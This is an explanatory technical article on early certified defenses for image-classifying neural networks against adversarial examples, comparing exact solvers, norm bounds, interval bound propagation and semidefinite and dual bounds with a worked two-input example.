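# Interval bound propagation and other early certified defenses for neural networks, compared with dual-based bounds

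## What does it mean to certify a neural network?

A certified defense trains a classifier, usually a neural network, and provides a mathematical proof that no change to an input smaller than a stated size can alter the predicted class. Researchers developed these defenses in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from ordinary ones too little for a person to notice but make a network give the wrong answer. The early methods include exact solvers, norm bounds, semidefinite bounds, interval bound propagation (IBP) and bounds from linear-programming duality. They all address the same minimisation problem and differ mainly in how much precision they give up for speed.

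The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction almost arbitrarily. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some with a different number of layers or different training images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not the cause. A common illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly, while it gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

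Most early defenses hardened networks against the attacks known at the time. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, described the result as an arms race in which a defense held until somebody designed a new attack. They noted that attackers broke many of the defense papers at one leading conference before the review period had ended. A certificate is meant to rule out a whole class of attacks at once, including those that nobody has invented yet.

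### The problem in symbols

A proof needs an exact statement of which changes count. The usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the set of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original $x$ by more than the perturbation radius $\epsilon$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } i\}.$$

For an image, this means that every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. With two inputs, the ball is a square. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image, it is a cube with $2^{784}$ corners, far too many to check one by one. The ball only approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels by far more than $\epsilon$, and an $\ell_\infty$ certificate gives no protection against that. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry,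 Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted the ball and left better notions of visual similarity to future work.

The networks here are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector; a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps each positive number and replaces each negative one with zero. In Wong and Kolter's notation, with $z_1 = x$,

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0).$$

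The number $\hat z$ that enters a ReLU is its pre-activation. Convolutions, the standard operation in image classifiers, are also linear, so the same equations cover them. The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Now take an input $x$ whose true class is $y$, and a rival class $j$. The margin is the true class's score minus the rival's, $m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x')$, and the prediction is safe against that rival as long as the margin stays positive everywhere in the ball. To certify the input is therefore to show that

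$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne y.$$

With ten classes, there are nine such minimisations per image. A certificate is a proven lower bound above zero on each minimum. If the true label is unknown, the same calculation works with the predicted class in its place, but it then shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

The minimisation is hard because each ReLU can switch between on and off inside the ball, which makes the margin a piecewise linear function of the input. The set of final scores that the ball can produce, which Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope, is not convex for networks of several layers, so a search that only moves downhill may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

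A network with two inputs is enough to see how the methods behave. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between $-1$ and $1$, which is the ball with centre 0 and $\epsilon = 1$, and let

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2), \quad m = z_1 - 0.4\,z_2 + 1.2.$$

The sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ ranges from $-2$ to $2$. The pre-activation $s + 2$ is therefore never negative, so $z_2 = s + 2$ and the margin simplifies to $\max(s, 0) - 0.4s + 0.4$. This equals $0.4 - 0.4s$ for negative $s$ and $0.4 + 0.6s$ for positive $s$, so the true minimum is 0.4, reached wherever $x_1 = -x_2$. Because this minimum is positive, the network is robust. A bounding method certifies the network if its lower bound on the margin is above zero, and the method is tighter the closer that bound is to 0.4.

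### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

The obvious way to test robustness is to attack the network and see whether it holds. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack, starts from a random point in the ball and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

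Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Each step shifts every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the ball's edge.

The margin at the point PGD finds is an upper bound on the true minimum margin. If it is negative, the input is not robust. If it is positive, the true minimum could still be negative, so a certificate needs a lower bound on the minimum.

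Mądry and colleagues gave the best evidence that a thorough attack might come close enough to certification. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

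Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show such a point in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, for a handwritten "eight", image 1365 in the MNIST test set. They trained a network with IBP at radius 0.1, then attacked it at the same radius with 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an "eight". An exact solver, which searches the ball exhaustively, then found an image in the same ball that the network classifies as a "two".

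Their plots of the loss around the image suggest two reasons why PGD misses the harmful region. The region sits in a corner of the ball, and unless PGD's steps become small enough, the projection makes the search bounce from edge to edge without landing there. Over much of the ball, the gradient also points towards a different part of the boundary.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples that exist. For a small convolutional network at radius 0.1 on MNIST, the error under PGD was 4.11%, and the exact worst-case error was 4.38%. For the same architecture, trained and tested at radius 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD missed an adversarial example for almost 10% of test images. Misses were far more common when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge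 of the ball. More restarts might well have narrowed the gap, but repeated failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the margins stay positive throughout the ball of that radius around the input. It is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball. A verifier must be sound, because a certificate that might be false provides only heuristic evidence of robustness.

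Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a certificate or an adversarial example, while an incomplete verifier may fail to certify an input that is robust. Wong and Kolter's method is incomplete. When used as a detector on test images, it flags every adversarial example within the radius, but it also flags some harmless images.

Incomplete verifiers usually use a relaxation, which replaces the exact set of reachable activations with a larger set that is easier to optimise over. The minimum margin over the larger set cannot exceed the minimum over the exact set, so it is a valid lower bound. However, the larger set also contains points that no input can produce. In the two-input network, a relaxation that drops the link between $z_1$ and $z_2$ allows the pair $z_1 = 0$, $z_2 = 4$. No input gives that pair, since $z_2 = 4$ requires $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and then $z_1 = 2$. The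 margin at that pair is negative, so a verifier that uses this relaxation cannot certify the network, even though the network is robust.

Much of a verifier's work is finding out which ReLUs can switch between on and off. For each unit, it computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the pre-activation over the whole ball. If $u \le 0$, the unit always outputs zero, and if $l \ge 0$, it passes its input through unchanged. In both cases the unit is stable, meaning it is linear over the ball and needs no relaxation. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is unstable. It may be on or off, so the verifier has to examine both cases or relax the ReLU. In the example, the pre-activation of $z_1$ ranges from $-2$ to $2$, so that unit is unstable, while that of $z_2$ ranges from 0 to 4, so that unit is stable.

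Complete verifiers examine both cases, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every unstable unit. The number of unstable units depends heavily on training. Tjeng and colleagues found an average of about 121 possibly unstable units out of 4,804 in a network trained to minimise a dual bound, and about 546 in a network with the same architecture trained against PGD.

A complete verifier becomes incomplete under a time limit. For a network with only 500 hidden units, Tjeng and colleagues limited the solver to 20 minutes per image and could only bound the worst-case error between 14.36% and 30.81%.

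### Error rates, data sets and radii

Papers report up to three error rates for each network. The clean error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network gets wrong. The PGD error is the share it gets wrong under the attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case error. The certified error, also called the robust or verified error, is the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong or for which the verifier finds no certificate. It is an upper bound on the worst-case error.

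These measures of error can differ widely. For the small network at radius 0.4, the clean error was 26.13%, the PGD error was 39.22%, the true robust error computed by the exact solver was 48.98%, and the certified error from Wong and Kolter's bound was 62.49%.

The certified error depends on the verifier as well as the network, and researchers can lower it by improving either. A comparison of training methods is fair only if it uses the same verifier for every network, or at least one strong enough not to favour any of them. Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver with a ten-minute limit per image for most of the networks they trained, fell back on a relaxation when time ran out, and counted an image as attackable if both failed.

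Two image datasets dominate the early literature. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each has 10,000 test images. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so 2/255 is a shift of two levels. A digit is mostly black and white and stays legible under much larger changes than a photograph does. At a radius of 0.5, however, every pixel can move to mid-grey, so every digit can become the same blank square and no classifier can be robust on all of them.

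Some older results measure the radius on a different scale. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had also trained networks with interval-type bounds, but their radii applied to images after normalisation, so Gowal and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison. A CIFAR-10 radius of 0.007 on the normalised scale is only about 1/510 on the raw scale.

### Verifying a finished network and training with a bound

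A verifier can examine a network whose weights are already fixed. It can also take part in training, and Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, treat this as a separate line of research. The starting point is the problem that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of robust training: choose the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

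Computing the inner maximum exactly at every training step is far too slow, so every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute. Adversarial training uses the loss at the point found by an attack such as PGD. Tjeng and colleagues note that this loss is a lower bound on the worst case, so training can reduce it while the worst case stays high. Certified training uses an upper bound from a verifier, or an estimate of one. The worst-case loss cannot exceed a true upper bound, so pushing that bound low enough forces the worst case down too.

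A bound used in training must meet more requirements than one used only for verification. It must take little compute, because training evaluates it thousands of times, and it must have usable gradients with respect to the weights. Training also changes the weights to make the bound smaller, whereas verification leaves them fixed. A bound too loose to verify an ordinary network may therefore become accurate on a network trained with it, so a bound's tightness on a given network doesn't determine how good a network it can train.

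### Which came first

The interval arithmetic behind IBP predates the dual bounds, but the training recipe that made IBP competitive with them came later. Gowal and colleagues trace interval arithmetic to a 1958 paper by Teruo Sunaga, and in 2017 Tjeng and colleagues were already using it to compute pre-activation bounds for their exact solver. Wong and Kolter released their dual bound in November 2017, and in May 2018 Wong and colleagues added random projections that reduced the computation it required. Other groups tried training with intervals around that time, but the successful recipe, with its particular loss and gradual increase of the radius, first appeared in Gowal and colleagues' October 2018 paper.

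## How do exact solvers and norm bounds certify a network?

Two very different ways to look for a certificate existed before Wong and Kolter published their dual bound. An exact solver finds the true minimum margin but may need exponential time. A norm bound multiplies a few numbers computed from the weight matrices, which takes almost no time but often gives a result far below zero. For the two-input network from the previous section, the true minimum is 0.4 and the norm bound is −2.4.

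### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

Exact solvers use the fact that a ReLU is linear while it stays on or stays off. In the two-input network only $z_1$ is unstable, so the solver has two cases: the unit is on when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and off when $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The margin is linear in each case and its minimum is 0.4 in both, which certifies the network.

In a larger network, each case is a linear program that minimises a linear margin subject to linear constraints. These constraints describe the ball and fix the sign of every unstable pre-activation. A computer solves one such program easily, but $k$ unstable units give up to $2^k$ of them. One of the small MNIST networks in the previous section averages 121 unstable units, which give up to about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ programs. Solvers avoid checking them all by discarding many cases at once. If the states chosen for the first few units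 already contradict each other, the solver can discard every case that contains them, whatever the states of the remaining units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network probably does not exist. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a clause:

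$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

For each clause, $y$ equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The sum of $y$ over $n$ clauses reaches $n$ only when every clause holds, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach $n$ would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify.

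### Reluplex and Planet

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, searches for a violation of the property, such as an input in the ball with a negative margin. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that repairs violated constraints one at a time. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its pre-activation and one for its output, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the pre-activation. It repairs any variable outside its bounds, then picks a ReLU whose two variables don't match and changes one to fit the other. That change may break another constraint, which Reluplex then repairs. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also tightens the bounds on the variables as it goes, which shows that some ReLUs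 are always on or always off and need no split. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

The exact solver Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds per query, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three. Harder properties took far longer. For one property, about how the networks score a distant and slower aircraft, Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to complete the proof on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

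The time also rose steeply with the radius. Around one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at radius 0.01, in 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and in 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. That input had five coordinates, whereas an MNIST digit has 784. Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its developers conceded that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness, so its proofs could be wrong.

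*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used a different approach in a tool called Planet. A satisfiability solver, a program for logic problems like 3-SAT, chooses the states of the units, and a linear program checks whether any input could produce them. If none could, Planet looks for a small group of these choices that is already impossible and records it so that the search never tries that group again. Planet also handles max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs and which Reluplex did not support.

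Planet's linear program uses the triangle relaxation that later became the basis of the dual bounds for units whose state is still open. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that this relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that Planet has no rule for choosing which unit to split first. The relaxation seems to account for much of Planet's speed. On 500 test problems about colliding vehicles, the commercial solver Gurobi was too slow to be practical by itself. When Ehlers added the relaxation's constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

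Images were still hard. Ehlers trained a small MNIST network with 48 max-pooling units and 18 ReLUs, and tested whether noise could turn one "3" into a "4". With the pixels near the border held fixed, the Planet solver took 1 minute 47 seconds to rule this out for changes of up to 8% of the brightness range. At 12%, it had no answer after four hours. A full certificate for that image would have required the same check for the other eight classes.

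### Turning a ReLU into a binary variable

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies have spent decades improving solvers for such programs, and a verifier can use them if it can express a ReLU in this form. For an unstable unit with pre-activation $\hat z$, output $z$ and pre-activation bounds $l < 0 < u$, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

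$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le \hat z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $z = 0$, and the second then requires $\hat z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $z = \hat z$, and the first requires $\hat z \ge 0$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. In the two-input network, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for $z_1$, and the two values of $a$ correspond to the two cases solved by hand above.

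The solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation again. If that settles the question, it stops. Otherwise it picks a binary variable, solves the problem with $a = 0$ and with $a = 1$, and repeats as needed.

Accurate values of $l$ and $u$ matter because they determine which units need a binary variable and how tight the relaxation is. Tjeng and colleagues compute them for every unit with fast interval arithmetic, then run a slower linear program only for units that still appear unstable. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on a small MNIST network. The average rose to about 4,600 seconds when they replaced $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, as several earlier verifiers had done. They also estimate that their verifier finds the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex,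 although they took Reluplex's times from another group's paper.

The table gives their averages per image for six networks. The MNIST radius is 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255.

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, dual bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, PGD | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, dual bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 |
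| MNIST, large convolutional, dual bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The total number of ReLUs does not predict solve time well. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained against PGD takes almost 40 times as long as the one trained with the dual bound, for which the solver did not have to branch on more than 95% of the images. The slowest network in the table has only 500 ReLUs, but more than half of them are unstable, and the solver could not rule out any rival classes in advance. For the three networks trained with the dual bound, it ruled out an average of almost seven of the nine.

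The solver reached its 20-minute limit for only 0.31% of the images on the residual network, but that network misclassifies 73% of unperturbed test images. The result shows that a complete verifier can handle more than 100,000 ReLUs when training has made nearly all of them stable, but not that it can verify an accurate classifier of that size.

Small changes to a trained network can also make it easier to verify. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the proven upper bound on the worst-case error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The solver found successful attacks on about 15% of images both before and after, so much of the original gap between that rate and the upper bound probably came from the solver running out of time.

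Even the fast cases are too slow for training. For the small network trained with the dual bound, checking the 10,000 MNIST test images took about 10 hours on eight processors. At that rate, one pass over the 60,000 training images would take about 60 hours, and training needs many passes.

### Multiplying the layer norms

Norm bounds avoid the search by using a Lipschitz constant to limit how fast the scores can change as the input moves. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $L d$. If the margin has constant $L$ and equals $m(x)$ at the input $x$, it cannot fall below $m(x) - L\epsilon$ anywhere in the ball.

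For a whole network, a valid constant comes from multiplying the constants of the layers. With $\ell_\infty$ distances, a weight matrix $W$ has the constant

$$\|W\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}|,$$

the largest row sum of absolute weights. If each input to the layer moves by at most $d$, output $i$ moves by at most $d$ times the sum of row $i$. The added constant vector cancels out when two outputs are subtracted, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. Let $w_j$ be the row of weights that turns the last hidden layer into the margin against class $j$, and let $W_1, \dots, W_k$ be the earlier weight matrices. Then

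$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m_j(x') \;\ge\; m_j(x) - \epsilon\, \|w_j\|_1\, \|W_k\|_\infty \cdots \|W_1\|_\infty,$$

where $\|w_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in that row.

In the two-input network, both hidden units have weights 1 and 1, so the first layer's norm is 2. The margin's weights are 1 and −0.4, so its norm is 1.4. At the centre, $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 2$, so the margin is 0.4. With $\epsilon = 1$, the margin can change by at most $1.4 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the lower bound is $0.4 - 2.8 = -2.4$. The largest radius this method can certify is $0.4 / 2.8 = 1/7$, although the network is robust at every radius.

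A loss of the full 2.8 is impossible, because $z_1$ would have to fall by 2 while $z_2$ rose by 2. At the centre, $z_1$ is already zero and cannot fall, and $z_2$ rises only when $x_1 + x_2$ rises, which raises $z_1$ too. The bound doesn't account for either constraint because the norms depend only on the sizes of the weights. Every further layer can add another such overestimate, and the product of the norms can grow exponentially with depth. The bound is quick to compute, since the norms don't depend on the input and one calculation serves every image.

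### Parseval networks

Training can limit the large norms that loosen the bound. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of these constants could not grow with depth. They used the $\ell_2$ norm, or straight-line distance, for which a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

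Computing that value at every training step would be slow. Instead, after each ordinary update they adjust the weights with

$$W \leftarrow (1 + \beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W,$$

where $\beta$ is a small number such as 0.0003. The adjustment changes a singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1 - \sigma^2)$, so values below 1 grow and values slightly above 1 shrink. The rows of the matrix become nearly perpendicular, with length close to 1. Where a residual network would add the outputs of several layers, a Parseval network takes a weighted average, because a sum could raise the constant above 1.

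On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network classified 96.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.63% for the same architecture with standard training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the Parseval network was 55.41% accurate under an attack about one hundredth the magnitude of the image, compared with 44.62% for the standard network. But when both networks were also trained on adversarial examples, the Parseval network was less accurate under the strongest attack on CIFAR-100, at 39.56% compared with 51.78%.

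All these figures come from a one-step gradient attack, and Cisse and colleagues reported no certificates. The mismatch of norms would also have weakened any $\ell_\infty$ certificate. Changing each of 784 pixels by $\epsilon$ produces an $\ell_2$ change of $28\epsilon$, so covering the usual MNIST radius of 0.1 requires a guarantee for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.8. Parseval training is therefore better described as a way to reduce a network's sensitivity than as a certified defense.

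### A bound for each input

A single constant for the whole network has to cover its steepest region, even if that region is far from the image in question. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bounded the slope only near the input. They also bounded the slope of the margin itself, so that changes common to both scores cancel. Their theorem guarantees that the predicted class $c$ stays the same for every change of size up to

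$$\alpha = \max_{R > 0}\, \min\left\{ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{\|y - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla m_j(y)\|_q},\; R \right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the norm that measures the change, and $q$ is the matching norm for gradients, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The fraction is the margin divided by the steepest slope within distance $R$, which is how far the input must move before the margin could reach zero. Since the slope bound holds only up to distance $R$, the guarantee cannot exceed $R$. A larger $R$ raises that cap but may also increase the steepest slope, which shrinks the fraction, so they search for the $R$ that gives the largest guarantee.

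The same argument works for the two-input network with $\ell_\infty$ changes. The margin's slope is 1.2 where $x_1 + x_2$ is positive and 0.8 where it is negative, so the certified radius is $0.4 / 1.2 = 1/3$. This is more than twice the radius from the norm product, but at $\epsilon = 1$ the lower bound on the margin is $0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$. Even an exact bound on the slope fails here because it ignores direction, and the slope of 1.2 occurs only where moving away from the centre raises the margin.

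The steepest nearby slope is hard to find, so Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it instead, and only for $\ell_2$ changes. Their bound for neural networks covers a single hidden layer with a smooth version of the ReLU. They computed the range of each hidden unit's pre-activation within distance $R$, which limits the unit's slope, and then combined the worst cases for every pair of units. The method could in principle handle more layers, but it would have to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation grows quickly. On networks with 1,024 hidden units, the guaranteed radius was on average between 1.4 and almost 8 times as large as with a global constant, depending on the data set and the training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

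For training, they replaced the bound with a simpler penalty on the slope differences at the training points. For each training point and each pair of classes, they compute the squared $\ell_2$ length of the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and the penalty is the average of these values. They report that this increased both the guaranteed radii and the size of the changes an attack needed, at similar accuracy. But the penalty doesn't measure the slope elsewhere in the ball, so a low value guarantees nothing, and each certificate still needs the full calculation after training.

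Later work extended local slope bounds to deeper networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with Fast-Lip, a 2018 method of this kind, on MNIST networks with two and three hidden layers of only 20 units each. Because the norm product is an explicit function of the weights, it can also be included in the training loss. Subtracting $\epsilon$ times the product from each margin before computing the loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Minimizing this bound encourages smaller norms, but smaller norms also limit how sharply the network can separate inputs from different classes.

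## How does the semidefinite bound work?

Like the norm product, the semidefinite bound limits how fast the margin can change, but it treats the two layers of weights together instead of multiplying one number per layer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed it in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* for $\ell_\infty$ changes to the inputs of networks with one hidden layer. For the two-input network it gives −1.6, better than the norm product's −2.4 but still too low for a certificate.

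### From the margin to its slope

For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is $m(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ plus a constant. Here $W$ holds the first layer's weights, and $v$ is the true class's row of second-layer weights minus the rival's. When the input moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x'$, the margin changes by the sum of its slopes along the way. No coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon$, so

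$$m(x') \ge m(x) - \epsilon \max_{\tilde x \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla m(\tilde x)\|_1,$$

where the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The maximum has to be taken over the whole ball, not just at $x$. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that defenses that reduce the gradient only at the training points tend to produce sharp curvature nearby, and that stronger attacks then defeat them.

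By the chain rule, the gradient is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, where $s_i$ is the derivative of the $i$-th ReLU, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Finding the steepest point in the ball is hard, so the bound ignores how $s$ depends on the input and lets each $s_i$ take any value in $[0, 1]$. This cannot lower the maximum, because every on-off pattern that a real input produces is still allowed.

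In the two-input network, both entries of the gradient equal $s_1 - 0.4 s_2$, so the norm is $2\,|s_1 - 0.4 s_2|$. Its largest value is 2, at $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$, so with $\epsilon = 1$ the lower bound on the margin is $0.4 - 2 = -1.6$. No input turns on the first unit without the second, so the largest norm that occurs is 1.2. The norm product gave a bound of 2.8.

### From signs to a semidefinite program

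With 500 hidden units there are $2^{500}$ on-off patterns, so the maximum over $s$ needs a relaxation of its own. The first step is to write everything in terms of signs. The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector $g$ is the largest value of $t^\top g$ when each $t_i$ is 1 or −1. Each $s_i$ can likewise become $(1 + \sigma_i)/2$ with $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, because the maximum always occurs where every $s_i$ is 0 or 1. The problem is then

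$$\max_{t,\, \sigma} \; \tfrac12\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)(\mathbf 1 + \sigma).$$

If $y$ is the list $(1, t, \sigma)$, every term is the product of a weight and two entries of $y$, so the expression equals $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$ for a symmetric matrix $M$ built from the weights. Maximizing it closely resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a network of points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that a semidefinite program approximates it well, and Raghunathan and colleagues used the same approach.

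A semidefinite program is like a linear program, but its variables are the entries of a symmetric matrix $P$ that must also be positive semidefinite, written $P \succeq 0$. This means that $P$ has no negative eigenvalues or, equivalently, that $a^\top P a \ge 0$ for every vector $a$. The allowed matrices form a convex set, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

To use such a program here, let $P_{ij}$ stand for the product $y_i y_j$. Any list of signs gives a positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal. The relaxation requires only that $P$ is positive semidefinite and has no diagonal entry above 1:

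$$\max_{P \succeq 0,\; P_{ii} \le 1} \langle M, P \rangle,$$

where $\langle M, P \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A matrix can satisfy these constraints even if no list of signs produces it. With three signs, for instance, at least two must agree, so the three pairwise products add up to at least −1. The relaxation replaces each sign with an arrow of length at most 1 and each product with a dot product. Three arrows at 120 degrees to one another reach −1.5.

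The program can therefore overestimate the slope but never underestimate it. The final bound is $m(x) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{4} \max \langle M, P \rangle$. In the two-input network, the relaxation adds no further error, so the slope bound stays at 2.

The matrix $M$ contains only weights, and the input appears only in $m(x)$, so the same slope bound holds for every image. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and each pair requires its own program. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 10 minutes per program, or around 8 hours per network. After that, certifying an image means evaluating the network once and checking that each margin exceeds $\epsilon$ times its slope bound. However, the bound does not get tighter when units are stable around a particular image.

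### Training with the dual

Solving even one such program at every training step would be far too slow. Duality replaces the search for the best $P$ with a search over a list $c$ of ordinary numbers. For any $c$,

$$\langle M, P \rangle \le D\, \lambda_{\max}^{+}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0),$$

where $D$ is the number of rows in $M$ and $\lambda_{\max}^{+}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. To see why, split $\langle M, P \rangle$ into $\langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c), P \rangle$ and $\sum_i c_i P_{ii}$. The diagonal entries of $P$ lie between 0 and 1, so the second part is at most $\sum_i \max(c_i, 0)$. The first part is at most the largest eigenvalue times the sum of those entries, which cannot exceed $D$. The best choice of $c$ makes the two sides equal at the optimal $P$.

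In the two-input network, $D$ is 5. With every $c_i$ at zero, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.744, which gives a slope bound of $5 \times 1.744 / 4 \approx 2.18$. With $c = (1.2, 2, 2, 2, 0.8)$, the eigenvalue term is zero and the entries of $c$ add up to 8, which gives a bound of $8/4 = 2$. Both bounds are valid, and the second is the tightest the program can give.

Because any $c$ gives a valid bound, training can adjust it together with the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues added the right-hand side above to the ordinary loss as a penalty, with a separate $c$ for each pair of classes. Each step needs only the top eigenvector of a matrix, which a standard iterative method finds quickly. For MNIST, the matrix has $784 + 500 + 1 = 1{,}285$ rows. To save more time, they picked one class at random for each update and penalised only its nine pairs. Giving more weight to pairs that often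 determined whether an image received a certificate lowered both the certified error and the PGD error. The final values of $c$ gave certificates almost as good as those from solving the programs fully.

### The result on MNIST

The trained network had 500 hidden units, a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35% at radius 0.1. A network of the same size trained with Wong and Kolter's dual bound had a certified error of 26% at that radius. More hidden units did not improve accuracy much.

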